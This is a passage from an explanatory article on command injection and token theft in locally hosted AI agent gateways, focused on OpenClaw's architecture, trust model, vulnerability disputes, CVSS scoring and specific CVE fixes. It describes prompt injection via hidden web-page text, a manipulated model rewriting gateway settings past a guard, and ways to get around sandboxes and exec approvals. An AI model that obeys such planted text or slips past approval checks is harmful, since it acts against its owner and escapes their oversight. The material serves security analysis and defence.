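# Command injection and token theft in locally hosted AI agent gateways

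## What a local agent gateway is and what it controls

A local agent gateway is a program that runs on a person's computer and connects an AI model to that person's messages, files and command line. The model usually runs elsewhere, on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and produces only text. The gateway acts on that text by running commands, editing files, opening web pages and sending replies. It also controls who can give the agent instructions. People began to install these programs in large numbers around the start of 2026, and security researchers soon found serious vulnerabilities in them, often of the same kinds found in much older web software.

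Researchers have examined OpenClaw more closely than any other gateway. The software developer Peter Steinberger started this open-source project as a weekend experiment called "WhatsApp Relay" and released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. It became OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

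By then the project had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey from May by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), put the count above 330,000. In August, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog, called it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Users star a project to bookmark it, so these figures measure interest, not how many gateways are running. Still, the developer Simon Willison was struck in the first weeks by how many people were adopting it despite the difficulty of setting it up.

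The attention also brought scrutiny. OpenClaw accumulated 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to a count by Suwansathit and colleagues. A security advisory describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The project did not yet have a mature process for handling advisories.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a gateway's owner sends it a Telegram message from a phone, asking it to find the March invoices in the downloads folder and put them in a separate folder.

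The message goes to Telegram's servers first. A channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging platform, then picks it up on the owner's computer and checks the sender against a list of permitted senders. On the usual settings, most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation. Group chats must also be on a list. If the sender passes, the adapter works out which conversation the message belongs to and hands it to the gateway, which queues it.

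The next component is the agent runtime, which talks to the model. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, earlier conversation, the new message and any skills the owner has installed. A skill is an add-on, largely a file of written instructions, often from a public registry. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command with these arguments". Nothing has happened to the invoices at this point, because a tool call is only text until another program acts on it.

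Prompt injection also happens at this point. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model treats them as orders. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page that contains hidden text telling it to disclose what it knows. Steinberger called the problem unsolved across the industry when he announced the new name. Command injection and token theft instead exploit flaws in the ordinary code around the model, and an attacker can use some of these flaws without the model reading anything.

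The runtime handles some tool calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. When a command has to run on a machine, the runtime passes the call to the gateway, which keeps a register of connected machines and forwards the call to the right node host. A node host is the process that runs forwarded commands on a machine. It can be on the same computer as the gateway or on a different one. Phones can connect as nodes too and make their camera or location available. The gateway can also run commands directly on its own machine.

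The node host handles a command in three phases, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. It checks the command's text against a list of allowed commands, looks up whether someone has already approved it, and then executes it. OpenClaw calls the rules and prompts involved exec approvals. An owner can block all commands, allow only listed ones, or allow everything, and can separately choose whether the program should ask a human first. As of November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default policy for commands on a gateway or node host is "full", which requires no match with any list, and ordinary prompts are off, so commands can run without anyone approving them.

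Another setting, sandboxing, determines where the command runs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that confines the commands inside it. OpenClaw uses a Docker container unless the owner picks something else, and by default the container has no network connection and sees its own workspace instead of the agent's usual one. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, sandboxing was off by default in May 2026. A command outside a sandbox runs in the host's ordinary shell and can reach the host's files and processes. Even with sandboxing on, the gateway stays on the host, and the owner can let selected tools run outside the sandbox too. The developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

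The command's output goes back to the model, which may generate more commands or write a reply. The reply returns to Telegram by the same route.

These defaults tightly restrict who can talk to the agent but place few limits on what it does afterwards. That is a defensible choice for a personal assistant, which would be much less useful if it asked permission for every file it touched. But it means that security depends heavily on the gateway correctly identifying who is giving the orders.

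### The operator's way in

Besides chat, the gateway accepts direct connections from the command-line tool, the desktop app, automated scripts and a browser page. These clients can do far more than send messages. OpenClaw calls them operators, meaning people or programs that the gateway accepts as authorized to control it.

By default, these connections go to the address 127.0.0.1 on port 18789. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or loopback, to connect to itself. Traffic to this address never leaves the machine, so another computer cannot connect directly to a program that listens only there, but a browser on the same machine can. The port number identifies which program at the address receives the connection.

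Ordinary web traffic consists of a request and an answer, but a WebSocket connection stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. This suits a program that streams an agent's work as it happens. Operators and node hosts use the same WebSocket interface, which, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, exposes all of the gateway's functions: chats, models, sessions, connected machines and approvals. An outsider who gets an administrator's connection can therefore reach all of these functions through it.

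The most important checks therefore happen when a client connects. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies that the client's first message must be a request to connect, and the gateway closes the connection if it receives anything else. The request includes a credential, usually the gateway token or a password. The token is a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity. OpenClaw adds a second check, in which the client identifies its device and signs a random challenge. Someone must approve a new device before it can connect. For a direct connection from the same machine, though, the gateway can grant that approval automatically for the owner's convenience, which leaves the token as the main safeguard.

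A connection also has scopes, which are named permissions. The main ones in OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* are these:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Viewing status, logs and conversations |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages, invoking tools, relaying commands to node hosts |
| `operator.approvals` | Using the functions that handle exec approvals |
| `operator.pairing` | Approving, removing and managing devices |
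| `operator.admin` | Everything above, plus changing the configuration and updating the program |

The developers present scopes as a guard rail among parties who already trust one another. The table supports this description, since a client with `operator.write` can already invoke tools, and a tool can run commands under the default approval settings.

Most people use the gateway through the Control UI, a browser page that the gateway serves on the same port. There an operator can chat with the agent, edit the configuration file, install skills, change API keys, approve new devices and update the software. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the operator can also edit exec approvals for the gateway and for each node host. Anyone with an administrator's connection can therefore loosen the rules that restrain the agent before sending it a command.

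### What each part holds

An intruder's gain depends on what the program has in its keeping. In OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* the developers advise owners to assume that anything in the program's data folder may contain secrets or private data, and they itemise the contents. Sorted by the parts of the request above, the holdings look roughly like this:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
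| Channel adapters | Logins for the chat accounts (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and others) and the lists of permitted senders |
| Gateway | Its own access token, the configuration, and access tokens for outside tools |
| Agent runtime | API keys or logins for the model providers; transcripts of past sessions |
| Node host | The files and processes of the machine it runs on |
| Control UI | A copy of the gateway token in the browser tab |

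Transcripts can contain private messages, the contents of files the agent has read, the output of commands, and any password the owner has pasted into the chat. OpenClaw redacts logs and transcripts, but this kind of filter can only remove what it recognises.

### Why an old web flaw costs more here

Someone who steals an agent gateway's token may be able to run commands on the owner's computer without exploiting another flaw, because the gateway is designed to run commands. With a home media server, a stolen token would let a stranger rearrange or delete the film library. To read the owner's mail or run programs on the machine, the stranger would need a second flaw that turns control of the media server into control of the computer.

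The damage can also extend beyond the machine, because the stored logins are for services hosted elsewhere, and an intruder who steals them no longer needs access to the machine. The gateway can also send messages as its owner, and by default an agent with access to the messaging tool can do so across different conversations and chat platforms. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that a compromised gateway gives an adversary access to every component it mediates. They attribute 121 of the 470 advisories to the gateway's WebSocket interface, more than to any other part of OpenClaw, and 54 of those 121 are rated high or critical. Such counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look, but one would also expect the worst findings to be in the gateway.

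Remote-login software has run commands for anyone with the right credential for decades. A gateway differs in how much outside material it takes in (messages, web pages, other people's skills) while holding the keys to so many accounts. How much an intruder gains also depends on the installation. For an agent that a whole company shares, the project recommends a dedicated machine or container with its own accounts, and no sign-in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. An intruder would gain less from that setup than from a gateway on a laptop its owner also uses for banking.

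Other kinds of software are in the same position as OpenClaw. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, run shell commands and edit files on a developer's machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that AI programs use to call outside tools and data sources. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP bridge carries traffic between programs that connect in different ways. Programs that use MCP often start a local server by running a command taken from a settings entry, which is an obvious place for command injection. Local model servers run the model itself on the owner's hardware and answer requests on a local port. Docker has published instructions for running OpenClaw on such a model without any API keys, which removes one kind of secret from the machine but adds another program that listens for requests.

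Two types of flaw recur across this software. In command injection, input that a program should treat as data, such as a file name or the value of a setting, becomes part of an operating-system command or changes what that command does. In token theft, an outsider obtains the gateway's access token and can use it to give the gateway instructions as an operator.

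## What counts as a vulnerability in software built to run commands

In most software, a bug that lets an outsider run commands on the machine is among the most serious. An agent gateway runs commands because its owner wants it to, so a command running on the machine is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. Whether there is a vulnerability depends on who caused the command to run and whether that person had permission.

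A security boundary separates parties with different permissions and includes a mechanism that enforces the difference. The gateway's token check, which separates operators from everyone else, is one such mechanism, and the sandbox is another. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone cross a boundary without the required permission, so software can do dangerous things without having a vulnerability.

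### Four cases

When the owner asks the agent to delete a folder and the gateway runs the command, nobody has crossed a boundary, because the owner already had the right to delete the folder. If the model picks the wrong folder, the mistake may be disastrous, but it is not a security flaw.

A stranger's message that leads to a command is harder to classify, because the classification depends on how the message got in. OpenClaw normally ignores senders who are not on the owner's list, so a defect that lets a stranger past that check is a vulnerability. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one in the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service. The adapter accepted a sender if either their permanent account ID or their display name was on the list. Users can change their display names, so a stranger could take a permitted person's name and give the agent instructions. The developers fixed this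 by checking only the permanent ID.

If the owner had opened the channel to everyone, a stranger's message could run a command without any defect in the gateway, because the owner had removed the boundary. The stranger might also use prompt injection, for instance in an email that the agent reads for its owner. The gateway then correctly identifies the owner as the person in charge, but the model follows the attacker's text. Whether the attack crosses a boundary depends on the checks between the model and the shell. If the owner requires approval for unlisted commands and the attack gets around that requirement, the approval check is defective. If approvals are off, the attack doesn't cross a boundary, because there is no approval check.

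If someone connects with the gateway's token and switches off the sandbox, the gateway is working as designed. It accepts the token as proof that the caller is an operator, and an operator with administrator permissions can change settings.

A website that obtains the token can send exactly the same request, and the gateway will respond in the same way. The vulnerability lies earlier, in whatever let the token reach the website. CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw of this kind, in which a link could make the Control UI send its stored token to an outsider's server. The outsider then had operator-level access, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026). (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own code on someone else's machine.)

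### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out whom the software trusts. The developers support one trust boundary per gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration file counts as a trusted operator. People who do not trust one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

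This leads the developers to reject reports that would alarm the operator of an ordinary web service. For example, an agent running outside a sandbox can by default read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those of other users. This would be a serious breach in a service with many unrelated customers, but the developers treat it as expected behaviour on a gateway that one person or team controls. They also accept the default that lets commands run on the host without an approval prompt, calling it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

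OpenClaw's *Security Policy* does not treat the model as trusted and tells readers to assume that outside text can manipulate it. The policy names five sources of security boundaries: trust in the host and its configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and exec approvals. Prompt injection counts as part of a vulnerability only when the attack crosses one of these boundaries.

In an advisory from May, the rule favoured the reporter. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, with a guard meant to keep the model from changing sensitive settings. The guard relied on a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings, which fell behind as developers added new settings to the program, so a manipulated model could change, for example, how commands run or where credentials go. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed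 unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the maintainers kept the rating at high because the guard was the explicit boundary between model and operator. They replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of settings the model may change and blocked all others.

The policy includes exec approvals among the boundaries, but also describes them as guardrails against accidental commands and not as a way to separate users from one another. The two descriptions are compatible because a manipulated model that gets around an approval crosses a boundary, while a teammate who does so does not, since the teammate was already trusted.

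Other projects also publish exclusions, as the blog post *not a security issue* (2026) documents. The developers of curl, a command-line program for transferring data, list sixteen categories of bug that they do not treat as security issues. One covers attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a crafted curl command, since an attacker who can do that could get the victim to run something much worse. Chrome's developers exclude attacks by someone who can already run code as the user. By the same logic, OpenClaw does not count misuse by someone who already holds the token as a vulnerability.

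The comparison with curl is weaker for prompt injection, because a model rather than the user chooses the agent's commands, often just after reading text from strangers. OpenClaw's developers accept that the model is untrustworthy, but their default settings let it run commands on the host without approval. Much of the dispute over OpenClaw's security is about whether that default is acceptable.

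### The dispute over rejected reports

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports through GitHub, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, according to *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog. The other 28 were in neither group. Of the 109 reports rated "critical", the maintainers published 14 and closed 95, or 87%. These figures imply that they closed 54% of the rest.

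Steinberger, who wrote the post, concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. His examples include reports that call it remote code execution when the agent runs a command, and reports that someone with the token can do bad things. The maintainers were right to close these reports, which match the owner and token-holder cases above. He also blames incentives, since a published vulnerability in such a prominent project helps a researcher's career.

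Some of the 87% may reflect honest misjudgment. Command execution is usually the worst outcome a researcher can demonstrate, and it is easy to reach in an agent gateway, so a reporter who has not read the trust model could in good faith rate almost anything as critical. The maintainers also judged these reports against their own policy, and outsiders cannot easily review the ones they rejected. The figures therefore measure how often reporters and maintainers disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability, not how many of the 746 reports described something harmful.

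Researchers object that the trust model does not match how people use the software. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that developers built each part of OpenClaw as though its inputs came from known, cooperative sources. They consider this defensible in a closed system, but OpenClaw takes in messages, web pages and add-ons from almost anywhere. They also found that each component applied its own trust rules, so several moderate flaws could combine into a serious one.

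In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) extracted 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit comments about OpenClaw. The most common types were restricting what the agent can access (27%) and isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%). The researchers infer that users are often making up for weak or missing safeguards, and argue that these protections should be on by default. Their inference is plausible, but people on Reddit also recommend backups and strong passwords for software with good defaults.

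Some of the best evidence for the researchers comes from OpenClaw itself. Steinberger writes that companies now run it in production, and that most of the hardening work addresses threats from multiple users that most owners never face. The project's official pages have also contradicted one another. According to the trust page, the gateway denies unlisted commands by default and asks the user, but the documentation gives the opposite default. The trust page may describe an older version, but an owner who relied on it would believe that a protection was on when it was off. The post on exclusion lists sensibly proposes treating a mismatch between documentation and behaviour as a security issue if the documentation promised a protection that somebody relied on.

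The trust page also has the sentence "Nothing is out of scope", while the security policy has a long list of exclusions. This conflict is milder because the trust page lists the products the security programme covers, and the policy excludes types of report.

Both sides have also argued over *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complains that they gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the failures as what ordinary users get. His objections to the administrator rights and disabled guardrails are fair. But according to the security policy, sandboxing is off by default, so in that respect the test resembled an ordinary installation.

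The maintainers have the stronger case on shared agents. They clearly warn users that people who share an agent share its powers, so it would be odd to call this a hidden flaw. The researchers are more convincing about defaults. If a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only when it gets past a check, then turning the check off by default means the same attack no longer counts, though users are no safer. The policy is a workable way to sort bug reports, but behavior it classes as "not a vulnerability" can still put an owner at risk.

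Both sides would count theft of the gateway token as a vulnerability, because it lets an outsider get past authentication. Command injection is more open to dispute, because an attacker must already be logged in to exploit some of these flaws.

### Identifying and counting flaws

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness, which the non-profit MITRE maintains. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a severity scale from 0 to 10.

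A CVE number doesn't show what kind of flaw it identifies, so analysts add a CWE category. The choice is easy for CVE-2026-24763, a command injection through an environment variable in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. GitHub's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026) puts it under CWE-78, the category for operating-system command injection. The token leak is harder to classify. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) puts it under CWE-669, "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", but GitHub's advisory for the same flaw uses CWE-668, so a search for token thefts under only one of these categories would miss the other label.

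The number of advisories is also an imperfect count of flaws. The GitHub Advisory Database has two entries for the token leak. GitHub withdrew the earlier one, *Duplicate Advisory* (2026), on the day it appeared.

Subject to those cautions, two studies show roughly where OpenClaw's problems lie. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted their 470 advisories by the part of the system at fault and examined the code changes that fixed selected ones.

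| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket interface | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (allowlists and approvals) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the chat channels, where the software decides whose instructions to accept, account for just over half of the advisories. The ranking has changed since the researchers' February snapshot of 190 advisories, when command policy came first with 46. By April, command policy had gained 31, the gateway 81 and the channels 84. A change that large within two months probably reflects where people were looking for flaws as well as where the flaws were.

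Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. This low count does not show that prompt injection is rare, because the maintainers close reports of prompt injection that crosses no other boundary, and few of those reports would reach a collection of advisories.

Akhond and colleagues used sources that had not passed through that filter. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, and used two language models to pick out 1,218 that might concern security. Human reviewers kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues that carried a security label in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository. Two people then independently assigned CWE categories to each report, and a third settled disagreements. They identified 521 instances of weaknesses, because one report could describe several.

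Access problems, such as weak authentication and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the instances, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. The injection group also includes prompt injection and poor checking of input in general, so the 16.7% does not measure how many of OpenClaw's problems are command injections. Token theft has no group of its own and could fall under access, exposure or a smaller group for secrets.

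The York researchers call these reported concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Reddit supplied 63% of the instances, at about two per post, while the GitHub issues averaged about one each. A long Reddit complaint that lists many problems therefore counts for more in the data than a precise bug report. People whose agents work without incident also have little reason to post, and companies tend to handle their problems privately.

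The two studies used different material and different categories, but both found more trouble with authorization than with any other task.

### Two different flaws with the same score

CVE-2026-25253 (the token leak) and CVE-2026-24763 (the command injection) both score 8.8 out of 10, near the top of the "high" band of 7.0 to 8.9. An attacker can use the token leak without an account, but only by getting the owner to click a link or visit a page. The command injection requires the attacker to be logged in already and doesn't depend on anyone else's actions.

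FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* explains how such scores arise. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and most of the answers correspond to a fixed number:

| Question | CVE-2026-25253 (token leak) | CVE-2026-24763 (command injection) |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Across a network: 0.85 | Across a network: 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
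| What privileges does the attacker need? | None: 0.85 | Low: 0.62 |
| Must another person do something? | Yes: 0.62 | No: 0.85 |
| Does the harm reach beyond the component's own security authority? | No | No |
| How much harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High: 0.56 for each | High: 0.56 for each |

The first part of the score, impact, combines the three kinds of harm. When the answer about security authority is "no", the calculation for both flaws is:

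Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The second part, exploitability, multiplies the first four answers by a constant:

Token leak: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Command injection: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The total is 8.708 in both cases, which the rules round up to 8.8. Databases usually show the two parts rounded to 5.9 and 2.8, as CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24763* does, so these add up to 8.7.

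The results match exactly because the formula multiplies by 0.62 if an attack needs a login and 0.85 if it doesn't, and uses the same two numbers for needing a click. The score would be 9.8 with neither requirement and 8.0 with both. FIRST's working group chose the numbers so that scores would roughly match its members' judgements of severity across many combinations of answers. The group did not measure whether a login stops as many attackers as a click does.

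Anyone on the internet can send an OpenClaw owner a link, but exploiting the command injection requires logging in. Under the project's trust model, someone who has logged in is a trusted operator and by default can already run commands through the agent. On a gateway with one user, only the owner and anyone who has already stolen the owner's credentials can exploit the command injection. The flaw matters more when a team shares the gateway and some members have limited permissions.

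The harm differs too, although both flaws have the highest rating for all three kinds of harm. GitHub describes the command injection as affecting commands inside the container. With the stolen token, an attacker could change the sandbox settings and run code on the machine that hosts the gateway. FIRST tells analysts to count only the additional access an attacker gains. Under that rule, the command injection should arguably have a lower impact rating, at least where the attacker could already run commands in the same container.

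The question about security authority is the closest to a test of whether an attack crosses a boundary, and analysts answered "no" for both flaws. Answering "yes" would have moved both into the critical band, with the token leak at 9.6 and the command injection at 9.9. The order changes because the formula then gives a low-privilege login a higher value, 0.68. The argument for "yes" is stronger for the token leak, since its effects extend to the host. But a scoring rule that could put the command injection first is a poor guide to which flaw should worry someone running a gateway on a laptop.

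Base scores also leave out whether attack code exists. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a public proof of concept for the token leak on 3 February, and a day later it listed known exploitation of the command injection as "none". CVSS has optional adjustments for the availability of attack code and of a fix. Both flaws have an official fix. If "none" is taken to mean that no attack code is available, the adjusted scores are 7.9 for the token leak and 7.7 for the command injection.

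The configuration-guard flaw from May also has a CVSS score of 8.8, with the same metric values as the command injection. For this flaw, the "low privileges" are those of a model acting on somebody else's text, and the attacker may have no account. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". An owner of a single-user gateway who had to choose which of the first two flaws to deal with first should have chosen the token leak, though version 2026.1.29 fixed both.

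## Command injection through environment variables and other inputs

A gateway rarely runs a command exactly as the model wrote it, because the surrounding code adds other text, such as a starting folder, a machine name or a value from the settings file. Command injection becomes possible when a program builds an operating-system command partly from outside input and lets that input change what the command does. This paraphrases MITRE's definition of CWE-78, which VulDB's *mcp-remote up to 0.1.15 authorization_endpoint os command injection* quotes.

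### A word counter, written twice

Suppose a small program counts the words in a note. The user types a file name, and the program adds it to the end of a line of text and sends the line to the shell, which interprets typed commands:

```
wc -w shopping.txt
```

Here `wc` is a standard word-counting program, `-w` asks it for words only, and `shopping.txt` is what the user typed. This works until someone has a note called `salt & pepper.txt`:

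```
wc -w salt & pepper.txt
```

In a shell, `&` means "start the program on the left in the background and carry on with the rest". The shell therefore tries to count the words in a file called `salt` and then to start a program called `pepper.txt`. Neither exists, so the user gets two error messages. Part of the file name has become part of the command's syntax because the shell received a single line of text, with nothing to mark where the programmer's part ended and the user's began. Here that happened by accident, but an attacker could deliberately choose a file name that makes the shell run a harmful command.

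A safer version doesn't use a shell. The program asks the operating system to start `wc` and supplies the arguments as a list:

```
program:     wc
argument 1:  -w
argument 2:  salt & pepper.txt
```

The file name arrives as one item, with its spaces and ampersand, and `wc` looks for a file with that name.

Even with an argument list, the program itself can misinterpret a file name. If the note is called `--version`, the common GNU edition of `wc` prints its version number and counts nothing, because it treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option. Many programs accept a bare `--` to mark the end of the options, so a careful programmer puts one before the file name.

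### Three ways an environment variable can do harm

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. For example, `TZ` sets the time zone, so changing it can make the same `date` command print a different hour. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, each call to the agent's command tool can include environment variables, which OpenClaw adds to the ones the command inherits.

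An environment variable can do harm if a program pastes its value into a shell command. The word counter has the same flaw, but with a different input.

An environment variable can also change which program a name refers to. The variable `PATH` holds a list of folders. When a command starts with a bare name such as `wc`, the system searches those folders in order and runs the first match. Someone who adds a folder to the front of the list can substitute their own `wc` for the usual one.

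Finally, a variable can change how the correct program loads or behaves. `TZ` does this harmlessly, but other variables specify extra code to load, a configuration file to follow or a helper program to start.

Only pasting is command injection in the strict sense. In the other two cases the command's text can be entirely innocent, so repairs to that text have no effect:

| Repair | Value pasted into shell text | `PATH` leads to a different program | Program loads or behaves differently |
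|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the value separately from the shell text | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Start the program by its full location | No effect | Stops it for that program, but not for others it starts by name | No effect |
| Refuse variables that are not on a short list | Stops it for refused variables | Stops it if `PATH` is refused | Stops it for refused variables |

### CVE-2026-24763, from cause to fix

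When sandboxing is on, OpenClaw uses Docker to run the agent's command in a login shell inside a container. The shell first reads the container's system-wide profile, which can reset `PATH` to a short standard list. If it does, commands can't find extra tools the owner has installed.

Konyer, in *fix*, a code change that followed version 2026.1.14, solved this by adding some shell text in front of the command. With a harmless value, the result looks like this:

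```
export PATH="/custom/bin:$PATH"; echo hello
```

This text runs after the profile, so it puts the custom folder back at the front of the list. `/custom/bin` is the value of a variable supplied with the command, and OpenClaw pasted it in as text. The same function already passed every variable, including `PATH`, to Docker safely as a separate argument. The double quotes in the pasted text offered little protection, because a shell still acts on some special characters inside them.

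According to OSV's *GHSA-mc68-q9jw-2h3v* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, the attacker had to be an authenticated user who could supply environment variables, and the gateway's Docker sandbox had to be on. Sandboxing is off by default, so the flaw affected only owners who had turned on this protection. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting clawdbot package, versions* (2026) gives the same condition and credits Berk Dedekargınoğlu with the report.

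Since a logged-in user can usually run commands anyway, the flaw matters more when something restricts the command but not its variables, such as when the person approving it sees only the command's text. The model can also supply variables. OpenClaw's patched code combines variables from the sandbox's settings with those in the individual call, which the model writes, and the call's values take precedence. An attacker might therefore have used a web page to manipulate the model and exploit the flaw without logging in, though the attacker could probably have had the model write the harmful command directly.

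According to the advisory, the injection takes effect "within the container context". The gateway gives Docker a list of arguments, with the pasted text inside a single item, so no shell on the host interprets it. A shell inside the container does, and an injected command runs there with the container's file access, network access and privileges. The advisory lists four possible consequences: unintended commands in the container, access to its files and environment variables, exposure of sensitive data, and greater risk if the container is misconfigured or privileged.

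GitHub reserved the CVE number on 26 January, and version 2026.1.29 contained the fix. The new code puts the value in an environment variable of its own and leaves only that variable's name in the shell text:

```
export PATH="${OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH}:$PATH"; unset OPENCLAW_PREPEND_PATH; echo hello
```

CVE Reports' *OpenClaw Command Injection* (2026) shows that the original fix put the value in a separate variable, `CLAWDBOT_PREPEND_PATH`, named after the program's older name. A shell parses a line before it fills in a quoted variable, so the value can no longer add a command to this line. OpenClaw's regression test, which checks that the old bug has not returned, supplies a `PATH` value that contains shell syntax and confirms that the value appears in the separate variable and not in the shell text.

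The fix is narrow. A custom `PATH` still goes to the front of the search list, which is the feature Konyer wanted to restore, so whoever supplies it can still influence which program runs for a given command name inside the container. The agent's own command also still passes through a shell, because the tool is meant to run shell commands.

### Variables that do harm without injection

OpenClaw lets an owner name a few simple tools, called "safe bins", that the agent can run without an allowlist entry. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026), from version 2026.1.21 until 2026.2.19, a changed `PATH` could make the gateway run a different program under one of these names. GitLab classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path (CWE-426), not as command injection. OpenClaw now accepts safe bins only from listed folders, by default `/bin` and `/usr/bin`, which ordinary accounts on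 most systems cannot change.

When automatic review is on, a second model reviews eligible commands that don't match any list. On the gateway's own machine, OpenClaw also records which file each program name resolves to during the review, and checks again just before running the command. If a new program has since appeared earlier on `PATH`, the gateway doesn't run it.

Variables that affect how a program loads or behaves have been harder to deal with. After version 2026.1.30, OpenClaw's fix blocked variables with names starting `LD_` or `DYLD_` for commands that run outside the sandbox. These variables control the loader, which brings a program's shared code into memory on Linux and macOS, so an attacker can use them to load their own code. The same change rejected `PATH` overrides on the host. OpenClaw's documentation described an exception for some node hosts, which accepted a `PATH` that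 added folders in front of the existing ones but did not replace them. This restriction is weak because the system searches the folders in order and runs the first matching program.

The maintainers have repeatedly had to extend this denylist of forbidden names. Version 2026.3.7 blocked variables that make a permitted tool start a helper program or load other configuration, as OSV's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* explains. Later that month, the maintainers added variables for Git and Amazon's command-line tool, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-41332* (2026), and then a larger group for package managers, Docker, compilers and encrypted connections, described in GitLab's *GHSA-cg7q-fg22-4g98* (2026). In April, GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) reported missing variables for build tools. Version 2026.4.10 blocked start-up variables for editors and a scripting language, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43584*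 (2026). In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53864* (2026) reported two more missing variables, both for Node.js, the runtime that OpenClaw uses.

The OpenClaw maintainers could keep adding names to the blocklist indefinitely, because every program defines its own variables and they don't know which programs an owner has installed. An allowlist avoids this problem by passing on a few necessary variables, such as the language and time zone, and dropping the rest. In May the maintainers adopted an allowlist for the settings a model may change, but the current documentation still describes blocked names for environment variables. With an allowlist, an agent would fail at some ordinary work, because developers' tools use variables for proxies, credentials and build options. But after six advisories of the same kind, a short allowlist that the owner can extend looks like the better default.

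Even a complete list protects only the parts of the program that use it. Before version 2026.3.22, the gateway did not consistently apply its shared policy on environment variables, according to OSV's *GHSA-39pp-xp36-q6mg* (2026). The fix routed variables for the gateway and node hosts through one check, which also rejects malformed names.

These advisories assume OpenClaw's usual trust model, but the gaps still matter because variables can come from less trusted sources. The June advisory names three: an override in a tool call, a block of variables in a skill, and a `.env` file in the agent's workspace. Programmers commonly keep a project's variables in a `.env` file, so an owner who asks an agent to work on a downloaded project may bring in variables that a stranger wrote.

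### Settings, machine names and web addresses

Other inputs can cause the same trouble. The advisories for three more flaws allow a comparison with the `PATH` case:

| Flaw | Input that changed the command | Who could supply it | Where the command ran | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24763 | Value of `PATH` | A logged-in user able to set variables | Inside the container | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 |
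| CVE-2026-25157 | Project folder or name of a remote machine | Someone able to influence the owner's connection settings | The remote machine or the owner's Mac | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 |
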